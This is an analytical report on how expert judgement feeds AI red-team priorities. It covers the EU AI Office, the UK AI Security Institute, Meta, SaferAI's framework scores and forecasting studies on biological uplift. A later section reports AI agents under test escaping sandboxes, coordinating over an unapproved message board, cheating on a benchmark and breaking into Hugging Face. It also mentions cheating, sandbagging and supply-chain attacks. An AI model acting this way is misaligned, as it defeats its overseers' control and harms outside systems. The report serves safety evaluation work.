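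A signatory that names "cyber-attacks" as a risk therefore also needs at least one scenario for it, which gives testers an actor and an outcome to work with. Signatories must also give the AI Office their safety frameworks, so the office may see reasoning that the public does not.

The AI Office and the signatories discuss such duties in a Signatory Taskforce. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a report by the civil-society project CADE (2026), describes the meeting of 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained how developers could use data on real use after release, alongside pre-release tests, to assess systemic risks. The team with twelve pathways could use such data to detect activity on one of the nine it never tested.

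The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wanted developers to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Under such a clause, a threshold that an expert panel set for the biological pathway would constrain developers much less once one rival had crossed it.

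CADE's account describes a meeting between a regulator and the companies it regulates. It mentions no expert ratings or scenarios, so nobody could trace a test to the meeting.

### How the UK institute chooses risks

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three factors that affect the institute's priorities. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also considers whether a government-backed research organisation is the right body to deliver the solution.

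The third factor concerns the institute's own role and has little to do with how dangerous a pathway is. Banks, for example, may be better placed than a research institute to stop fraudulent transfers, so the institute could rank telephone fraud lower than a developer would, even if both expected the same harm. This is a sensible way to divide work, but the institute publishes no weights or scores, so readers can't tell when this factor decided a ranking.

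The institute used these factors to choose six research areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research with both beneficial and harmful applications), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. It may change the list as it gathers views from governments, society and the national security community on new risks. The institute names many of its partners but does not report in its agenda how many people it consulted, what it asked them or which areas it rejected.

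For cyber misuse, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and other government specialists to identify harmful scenarios. It then defines the capabilities a model would need and tries to judge how much expertise an attacker would need to draw them out. At the time of the agenda, it had built more than 80 automated evaluations of increasing difficulty. Cyber and AI specialists also question the models directly, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could achieve. The agenda links the evaluations to cyber misuse as a whole but doesn't show which scenario each one is for.

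The AI Security Institute has explained more clearly how it chooses tests for autonomous systems. It starts with fault trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method for finding ways a system's controls could be inadequate. It regularly talks with developers and other researchers to learn which controls exist or are coming. Staff then sketch an argument that a system is safe and look for gaps in it to find future capabilities that could defeat the controls. They divide each dangerous capability into smaller ones and build tests for those, often with simulated websites and networks.

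The institute applied this process to autonomous self-copying. It broke the risk down into the abilities that self-copying requires, then built a benchmark of 50 tasks intended to cover them. A reader can therefore trace the tests back to the risk, but cannot see the expert judgements behind the breakdown, because the institute describes its consultation only as "regular discussions". Two engineers could break down the same risk differently, and the agenda contains no record of such differences.

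### National security and crime specialists

The AI Security Institute develops its criminal misuse scenarios with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security partners. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* says the work starts by asking what AI adds to criminals' capabilities today and what it will be able to do in the future. Staff identify areas of malicious use, then look for the critical stages where AI could make a crime more successful or extend it to more victims.

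The institute was most concerned about three capabilities. Models can generate realistic sound, images and video. They can also plan and reason, which is more useful to criminals when combined with web search. Agents may be able to carry out large numbers of crimes without supervision. The later fraud study covered some of these published priorities, testing reasoning and web search but not generated media or agents.

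In the research agenda, the AI Security Institute describes an earlier set of criminal queries, compiled with government partners, which tested whether a model would comply with a single written request. Another language model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only text, compliance and single exchanges, and it planned to build on them. The fraud study addressed the single-exchange limitation by using sequences of twelve prompts.

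The AI Security Institute also uses specialists as testers, who simulate criminals in red-team exercises. These exercises help it find new attack methods and inform its automated evaluations. Experts influence tests directly in this way, though the institute gives no example of a finding that became a particular test.

### Meta's threat-modelling workshops

Among developers, Meta gives an unusually explicit account of expert workshops. In April 2026 it updated its policy on catastrophic risks, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework describes periodic exercises in which Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new scenarios that could lead to them. If they identify any, Meta designs new assessments to test for them.

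As written, this procedure connects expert judgement directly to a test, though outside experts join either step only "where relevant" and the exact format may vary. But for some types of catastrophic risk, Meta says in a footnote that it must work with government officials because they have the necessary knowledge. The framework doesn't report how many people attended, what fields they came from or how the group settled disputes.

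Meta acknowledges "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI capabilities will develop and when. This would be an obvious place to publish a range of estimates, because a red team would plan differently if most experts expected a capability within a year and a few expected it in ten years than if opinion were evenly spread.

An outcome has to meet four criteria that closely resemble OpenAI's, but the baseline for novelty differs. Meta now asks whether anyone could cause the outcome without general-purpose AI, whereas OpenAI compares a model with the tools of a particular year. The previous version of Meta's policy referred only to "existing tools and resources", which could have included a competitor's chatbot. Under the new baseline, a dangerous capability doesn't stop counting just because several companies offer it.

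The framework lists eight outcomes: three in cybersecurity, three in chemical and biological risks, and two in loss of control. It describes twelve threat scenarios across these outcomes and gives examples of the capabilities that would enable each outcome. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Testers can measure against that figure, but they would first need a number for "significant financial loss", a phrase that appears in all three cyber outcomes.

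Meta changed several scenarios between versions. The first cyber outcome used to require the automated compromise of a company with best-practice security. The target now needs only the security typical for its type, which makes the scenario easier for a model to meet, but the attack must also cause mass casualties or significant financial loss. The change may have come from a workshop, but Meta doesn't attribute it to one, so readers can't tell whether an expert argued that the old target was unrealistic.

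Meta's two loss-of-control outcomes, in which people lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in operation, are new. Meta chose them because it found, through internal research and threat modelling, that many routes to disaster involve the same failures of control. Meta also says that it currently focuses on outcomes with more mature, measurable threat models, and that others need more research first. Testability therefore affects which outcomes reach the main list, as it does at OpenAI.

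### From Meta's scenarios to its tests

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* organises the company's safety tests by the risk domains in the framework. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version of the model that reasons for longer. Meta rated that version's chemical and biological risk as high without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

An outsider can therefore trace a chemical or biological test to a risk domain and to a rating that affected the release. The framework also commits Meta to explaining the scope and aims of each set of evaluations, which could connect individual tests with the twelve scenarios. The experts' comments in the workshops remain private, so even a complete report on a model would not show whether a scenario had unanimous support or was included because one person insisted.

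### How SaferAI scored the developers

Outside validation of such scenarios is one of 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The SaferAI researchers used these criteria to score twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

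To score well on outside validation, a company needs independent experts to review its finished risk models and to be accountable for their opinions. Meta scored 25%, and Stelling and colleagues quote its workshop passage as part of the evidence for that score. They credited Meta for involving outside experts in developing the models, but did not count this as validation because nobody outside the company reviewed the final versions. OpenAI and Amazon also scored 25%, based on their own frameworks.

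The assessment covers Meta's earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*. The 2026 version has almost the same passage about workshops and still makes outside involvement conditional, so the reasoning behind the 25% figure seems to apply to it as well.

The table shows this criterion beside two others relevant to what red teams test. One is whether a company prioritizes the most severe and probable risk models, and the other is whether outsiders vet its model evaluation methods.

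| Company | Outside validation of risk models | Priority for severe and probable risks | Outside vetting of evaluation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 50% | 0% |
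| Cohere | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the twelve companies combines a clear ranking with a strong outside check on it. The three with the best scores for outside validation score low on setting priorities, and the three that score best on priorities have little or no outside validation, though with so few companies this pattern may be chance. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company publishes severity and probability scores for its risk models, so outsiders have no ranking to examine.

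The companies also do not commit to updating their risk models when a red team finds something unexpected. NVIDIA scored 10% on this and the other eleven scored zero. If a team discovered a new form of telephone fraud during a test, it might report the finding, but the company's framework would not require anyone to reconsider the list of pathways.

Outside validation makes up only 2% of the overall score, because it counts for 20% of the risk modelling score, which is 40% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total. If Meta had raised its outside validation score from 25% to 100%, its overall score would have risen by only 1.5 percentage points. The score on this criterion is therefore a better guide than the overall ranking to how experts shape tests.

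The individual scores also need to be read with caution. Anthropic scored 50% partly because it said it expects security audits to include independent validation of threat modelling. That threat modelling concerns the theft of its AI models, and Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic does not mention independent validation for its main risk domains. Meta scored 25%, although it involved outsiders in modelling its main risks. Microsoft scored 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks, but the same assessment found no indication of risk modelling in its framework.

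SaferAI's criteria come from a risk-management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment, so a low score partly measures how far a framework is from SaferAI's own ideal. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check any that look generous.

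### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Google DeepMind's framework scored zero for outside validation, and the closest it came to citing outside guidance on risk tolerance was a reference to research and information from industry forums. Yet the company's cyber researchers used experts' estimates to look for bottlenecks in attacks when designing a test. They reported this in a research paper, and the framework does not commit the company to using experts' estimates again.

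OpenAI's paper on external red teaming describes its practice more clearly than its framework does. OpenAI staff set the first priorities, so they have the most influence over the list of priorities, and outside testers who receive it will naturally spend most of their time on it. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI's first framework strongly emphasised looking for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, and that a later version dropped this emphasis.

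Anthropic commits to making "a compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. This commitment concerns the quality of the result and doesn't specify who judges the case. Among the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found concrete scenarios or causal pathways only in Meta's and xAI's.

xAI's framework comes closer to documenting a consultation. It divides the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons into named stages, and it identifies four organisations that took part: SecureBio, RAND, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and EBRC, an engineering-biology research consortium. Readers therefore know whose knowledge went into the model. Stelling and colleagues do not report how these organisations contributed or whether they agreed.

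Amazon, for example, promises in general terms to work with governments, domain experts and industry peers on threat modelling, and describes a strong network of internal and external red teamers. It names no scenario that came out of this work, and Stelling and colleagues found no defined method for risk modelling in its framework.

### Different lists for fraud and self-copying

The published lists would give the team with twelve pathways little help in choosing between telephone fraud and self-copying, because they disagree about both.

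Meta's list of three catastrophic cyber outcomes includes fraud that AI has scaled up enough to cause enormous losses. Meta's examples of the enabling capabilities are running tens of thousands of online accounts and moving money through chains of financial accounts, neither of which concerns persuasion. A tester who followed this scenario would measure the volume of fraud a model can sustain. The UK institute instead measured how useful a model's written answers were to a fraudster, so a model could do badly on one test and well on the other.

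The UK institute has a 50-task benchmark for self-copying. Magic, a small developer, includes self-copying among its four main threat models. OpenAI placed it in a research category, and Meta does not name it in either of its two loss-of-control outcomes. Cohere explicitly rejects it and, in the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, calls studies of such risks "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

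Peppin and colleagues criticised the evidence on biological risk in similar terms, and several of the co-authors worked for Cohere. The resemblance doesn't prove that their paper influenced Cohere's list, but a record of who took part and their reasons would let outsiders check. Without individual ratings, nobody can tell whether these organisations disagree about the facts, define catastrophe differently, or have different responsibilities.

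### Reasons for withholding detail

Meta omits the individual steps of its scenarios and the full list of capabilities they require while it works out how to balance transparency with security. This is reasonable, since a detailed scenario could serve as a plan. But Meta gave nearly the same explanation in its earlier framework, so it had evidently not settled the balance by April 2026. The security concern also applies only to the content of a scenario. Disclosing how experts rated the scenarios, including their number and fields, whether they rated privately, and where they disagreed most, would not help an attacker.

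The AI Security Institute does not publish all its methods and research objectives, citing the sensitivity of its work, and it leaves dual-use science out of the agenda's detailed descriptions. In its fraud study, the institute described the workshops but withheld the prompts, which shows that partial disclosure is possible. xAI has named the stages of a biological threat model, which is further evidence that a company can publish the outline of one.

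A list of rejected pathways is harder to publish safely because it might point attackers to methods that nobody is testing for. An organisation could still report how many pathways it rejected for each reason, such as low uplift, lack of a test or lack of staff. Readers could then see whether pathways were missing because experts thought them unlikely or because nobody could measure them.

If developers could see the tasks in the Commission's private evaluation tools, they could train their models to pass them, and the scores would lose their value. Publishing the risk model behind the tasks would do much less damage. Publishing a threshold falls somewhere in between, since it would let everyone check the Commission's reasoning but might also encourage a developer to stop just short of the threshold.

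Meta's model reports may also omit trade secrets, and Meta promises to explain such omissions as far as it safely can. Trade secrecy could justify withholding details of how Meta trains a model, but it is a weak reason to withhold the number of outsiders who attended a workshop.

Companies may have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues point out that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised a three-round Delphi with 20 experts could be fined for recruiting 18, while a promise to consult experts "where appropriate" carries almost no risk. This is an inference, since no company has given this reason. If it is right, companies may find it easier to publish a report after each workshop than to promise a detailed procedure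 in advance, and outsiders would learn more from the reports.

### Comparison of the disclosures

| Body | Who took part | Procedure disclosed | What came out | Link to a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, chemical to nuclear risks | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors | Workshops with required outputs but no stated method for eliciting judgements | Nothing public found by October 2026 | None public yet |
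| UK institute, cyber misuse | National Cyber Security Centre, Laboratory for AI Security Research and other specialists | General statement of joint work on scenarios | More than 80 automated evaluations | To the domain, not to a scenario |
| UK institute, autonomous systems | Developers and other researchers | Structured engineering analysis, with general discussions | A 50-task benchmark for self-copying | To a set of abilities, not to expert ratings |
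| UK institute, criminal misuse | Home Office, law enforcement and national security partners | General statement on priorities; workshop topics published for the fraud study | Three priority capabilities and tests of criminal requests | Partial, through the fraud study |
| Meta | Internal experts, with outsiders "where relevant" | Two-step workshop process, without ratings or a rule for disagreement | Eight outcomes and twelve scenarios | To a risk domain; the workshop discussions are private |
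| OpenAI | Company staff, then outside testers | Staff set priorities and outsiders refine or widen them | Testing priorities and red-team findings | Some findings became automated tests |
| Anthropic | Auditors expected to validate security threat models | General commitment in the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored | No concrete scenarios in that framework | None shown in that framework |
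| Google DeepMind | Experts who estimated attackers' use of resources | Described in a cyber research paper, not required by its framework | An analysis of bottlenecks in attacks | Partial, for cyber tests |

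## Checking the priorities against later evidence

A red team that relied on an expert panel can compare some of the panel's judgements with later events, and so can outsiders who cannot see how the panel reached its ranking. If experts predict that a model will pass a certain test by a certain date, anyone can check the result on that date. Researchers can test an estimate of uplift in a controlled trial. After an incident, the team can check whether its list included the pathway involved. The ranking as a whole is much harder to check, because it mostly concerns disasters that may never happen.

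### What we can learn from a quiet year

A few years without a catastrophe barely help to distinguish one small risk from another several times larger, so they neither confirm nor refute a ranking. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic caused by people at 0.3%, another puts it at 1.5%, and the red team finds them equally credible. One such epidemic would raise the probability that the second expert is right from 50% to 83%. But the red team can't wait for an epidemic to check its priorities, and one that began with a laboratory accident might have nothing to do with AI.

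Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If testing the biological pathway leads the developer to add protections and no attack follows, the record looks the same as if the pathway had never been dangerous. Frequent telephone fraud also wouldn't show that the team was wrong to leave it untested, since the experts may have expected it but ranked it low because each case does limited damage.

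### When models would match the virologists

Dates are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do.

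The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

By the experts' own figures, the risk therefore rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, without anyone changing their mind about biology. A red team that had planned around 0.3% would have used the wrong number because the experts misjudged how soon a model would pass the test. However, the experts gave the 1.5% figure when a pass still seemed remote, and some may have pictured a model that was far more capable in general. After learning how soon a model passed, they could reasonably decide that the test meant less than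 they had thought.

Better evidence might have improved the forecast dates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says a model first beat human experts on the institute's own troubleshooting questions in mid-2024. The virology test used different questions and experts, but forecasters who had seen this result would have had reason to doubt a date after 2030.

The problem continued after that survey. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is also from the Forecasting Research Institute and covers forecasts for a later laboratory trial. It notes that benchmark performance has been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations.

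### How a late forecast removes a pathway from the plan

In the earlier example, experts gave telephone fraud 11 points and autonomous self-copying 10, so the team tested fraud. Suppose the experts reached 10 by judging that self-copying would deserve 50 points if the next model could do it, and giving that a 20% chance. A 22% chance would have tied it with fraud. A 60% chance would have given it 30 points, more than the biological pathway's 26. The experts could therefore be right about the harm and still keep self-copying out of the test plan because they expected the capability to arrive later than it did.

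Results on self-copying show how quickly such an estimate can go out of date. On 11 of the UK institute's evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. A panel briefed then with results from 2023 would have started with an outdated view of what models could do. The newer scores don't show that a model could copy itself across the internet, because the evaluations simplify the real task and the models still struggled with its later stages.

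The team should ask experts for two numbers, the chance that the next model has the capability and the harm if it does, and record both. If a pathway falls below the cut only because the capability was judged unlikely, a short automated test of each new model is enough to show whether the pathway needs another look.

### What experts expected from the novice trial

A model can gain a capability early and still help people less than experts expect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in summer 2025,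 the participants worked without instruction in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict them. These are the median predictions:

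| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the forecasts furthest from the actual rates. Their forecasts of uplift, which a red team also needs, look better. Their two medians imply that models would raise success by a factor of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the trial, they also estimated a factor of 1.3 for the core sequence, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. With 17 virologists and a range that wide, the match may be luck, but it is still a reason to score expert forecasts of a baseline and forecasts of uplift separately.

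The trial did find signs that the models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

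So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### How much uplift the trial rules out

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend that researchers decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, such as a fivefold increase in performance, and then test whether the data exclude an effect that large.

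The novice trial is reassuring by that standard, because the confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, well below five. But Righetti's calculation for GovAI assumed a rise of ten percentage points, and the trial does not exclude that. If the true rate without a model is 6.6%, a ratio of 2.62 would raise it to about 17%, an increase of just over ten points. The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions depending on the threshold, which the team should have chosen before seeing the data.

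### The UK institute's laboratory findings

The UK AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion from its own studies. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In other internal studies, novices with model access succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. The results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things.

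| | Novice trial | UK protocol study | UK laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hands-on work over eight weeks | Writing instructions | Hard laboratory tasks, not named |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025, with two more added in August | Frontier models, not named | Not named |
| Outcome | Completing three core tasks | A feasible protocol | Success at the task |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only | None reported |
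| Result | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) | Novices can succeed |

An odds ratio also sounds larger than the change in success rate it describes. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% in the other group, or 2.7 times the rate. That would still be a large effect, but only on writing a protocol, and the novice trial suggests that much of the difficulty comes afterwards.

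The studies also differ on whether participants who used a model more did better. The institute found that they did, while Hong and colleagues found no clear relation between use and success in cell culture. Neither result shows what extra use would cause, because participants decided how much to use the models. They may have asked more questions because their experiments were going well or because they were stuck.

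The institute's report doesn't include success rates for the laboratory studies or an estimate of how many novices would have succeeded without a model. The institute intends to publish more. Until then, a team can use the finding as a reason to test the later steps of the pathway but can't quantify the uplift.

### How much the trial should move the ranking

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and again estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

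If the biological pathway's score fell in proportion, it would drop from 26 points to about 17 and still rank second, ahead of fraud with 11. A result that surprised most of the forecasters would therefore not change the red team's choice, nor would it settle the wider dispute over how much priority biology deserves. A future trial could instead raise the score. The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine that 25% of people with newer models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them.

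Their estimates also moved closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to seeing one another's forecasts. Convergence from seeing others' forecasts may not mean the estimates improved, because the students in Zurich also converged without becoming noticeably more accurate as a group.

The trial covered only the models available during one summer. One of its researchers, writing for the evaluation non-profit METR (2026), counted four new frontier models released while it ran. He proposes running further trials about every six months and using benchmarks to assess models released in between. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not work for open-weight models.

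### The breach of Hugging Face

Incidents provide a different check because they can follow a pathway that nobody thought to ask the experts about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

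*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved shared message board. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents took part, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

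Other testers, including Anthropic, had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

### Whether the pathways were on anyone's list

Parts of this pathway were well known before July 2026. The table compares them with what developers and evaluators had published.

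| Part of the pathway | What existed beforehand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds and exploits software flaws | A Tracked Category at OpenAI, and cyber tests at several organisations | Tested; the breach happened during such a test |
| An agent breaks out of its sandbox | A UK institute benchmark from March 2026 | Tested elsewhere and seen at OpenAI, but not prevented |
| An agent goes outside its task to improve its score | METR's analysis of earlier incidents, from May 2026 | Listed and observed, but not prevented |
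| A model undermines the safeguards placed on it | A Research Category in OpenAI's 2025 framework | Listed for study, without the thresholds set for Tracked Categories |
| Many agents coordinate without permission | Not among the loss-of-control capabilities in the UK institute's 2025 report | Absent from that report's tests |

Cheating was the clearest warning. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, and about 25 of the 44 incidents METR analysed involved deception.

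Coordination was the clearest gap. The loss-of-control section of the UK institute's 2025 report concentrates on self-copying and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), both of which concern what a single model can do. An evaluator could run those tests on each of 1,200 agents without learning what they would do with a shared message board. One of the investigators titled a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", so even a specialist in these risks had not expected it.

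A broad entry such as "cybersecurity" would match almost any breach, so it would be too generous to say it predicted this one. A fairer test is whether a written scenario had the right actor, setting, means and outcome. SaferAI's scenarios have the wrong actor, because their attackers are people and SaferAI left out the one suggestion in which an AI agent was the attacker.

The setting that experts are asked to consider matters just as much. A panel asked to estimate the harm from releasing a model has no reason to consider harm from testing it. In July the danger arose during the evaluation, without a release or a malicious user. Even a perfect ranking of the twelve pathways would have missed it if the experts had been asked only about harm after release.

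### When the list was not the problem

Asking more experts about sandbox escapes would probably have changed little. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI also had a suitable safeguard in the guardrails on its public products, which would have flagged the activity as unsafe, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

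The public evidence about those two months comes mostly from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's internal threat models are not public, so a pathway that seems absent may have been on a private list.

The UK institute's experience also shows that knowing about a pathway is not enough to prevent an incident. The institute had a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March, and on 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, yet it still had to disclose an incident of its own. No ranking had prevented the incident, but the institute turned it into a test that evaluators can repeat on later models, which is closer to what a red team should do with such an event. By 28 September it had run simulations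 that test for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind during the incident.

### Scoring past forecasts

A team can score its experts on any question whose answer has become known. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

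Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, two experts made three forecasts for the same year:

| Question | Outcome | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model match specialists on a troubleshooting test? | Yes | 10% | 40% |
| Will novices with a model do significantly better in a trial? | No | 70% | 30% |
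| Will an agent act outside its permitted scope during a test? | Yes | 20% | 60% |

Expert A's score is (0.81 + 0.49 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.65, much worse than answering 50% throughout. Expert B's is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.20. Three questions are far too few to establish that B is the better forecaster, but they do show that A underestimated what the model could do and overestimated what people using it could do. The real virology forecasts went wrong in the same two directions, so raising every estimate to correct them would have made the uplift forecasts worse.

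The score is nearly useless for rare disasters. If no epidemic happens, an expert who said 0.3% scores 0.000009 and one who said 1.5% scores 0.000225, a difference too small to matter once ordinary questions are included. Knowing who is good at ordinary questions may not help much either. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who best forecast the trial gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the outbreak risk, compared with 0.3% for everyone. Both figures are low, and opinions within each group differed far more than the two medians did.

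The questions need exact wording and a closing date before anyone answers. "Will models become dangerous at virology?" is too vague to score, but it could be replaced with "Will any model beat this team on this test by 31 December?" Including a few questions about each pathway near the cutoff for testing helps, because the choice of tests depends on those estimates.

### When to ask the experts again

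A full Delphi is too slow to repeat after every model release, so the team can agree in advance which events will reopen a ranking and how much of it to reopen.

| Trigger | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A model gains a capability before the panel's median date | o3 on the virology test | Re-estimates the pathways that the date kept below the cut |
| A trial result falls outside the range the panel gave | The novice trial | Re-estimates uplift and leaves severity alone |
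| An incident follows an unlisted pathway | Coordination between agents | Holds a workshop to describe the pathway, then has experts rate it |
| An incident follows a pathway the team had tested | Escape from a sandbox | Investigates the test and the response before changing the ranking |
| A model gets new tools, or testers relax its safeguards | Cyber tests with reduced safeguards | Checks whether the conditions in the original questions still hold |
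| Six months pass without any of these | No event | Asks again about the pathways on either side of the cut |

Benchmarks could provide an earlier trigger for human trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that uses the results of past trials to predict uplift from a new AI model's benchmark scores. Researchers would run a new trial only when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. This would save a lot of money, since the novice trial cost $1.9 million. But that trial found a gap between benchmark scores and practical help, so the prediction would need to be tested against several more trials before a team could rely on it to cancel a trial.

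After an incident, the red team needs to know what failed before it can decide which priorities to reopen. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants these investigations to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether instances of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. A red team could similarly add a provisional pathway to its list within days and ask the experts to rate it once the facts are clearer.

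Each trigger also needs a named person who can stop a test. OpenAI had warning signs in May, but a rule that only scheduled a new expert panel would have left the agents running.

### Time for what nobody ranked

No list would have included everything that happened in July, so the team should keep some testing time outside the ranking. If it has 20 tester-days for a new model, it might spend 16 on the three chosen pathways and leave four for testers to investigate anything that looks strange. The one-fifth share is a guess, and no experiment has established the right share.

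Testers could spend some of those four days reading records of finished tests. An agent that passes messages to another agent may still complete its task and get an ordinary score, so the behaviour would show up only in the record of its actions. New exploratory tests need at least as much isolation and live monitoring as the planned ones, because testers who don't know what they are looking for can't predict what an agent will try.

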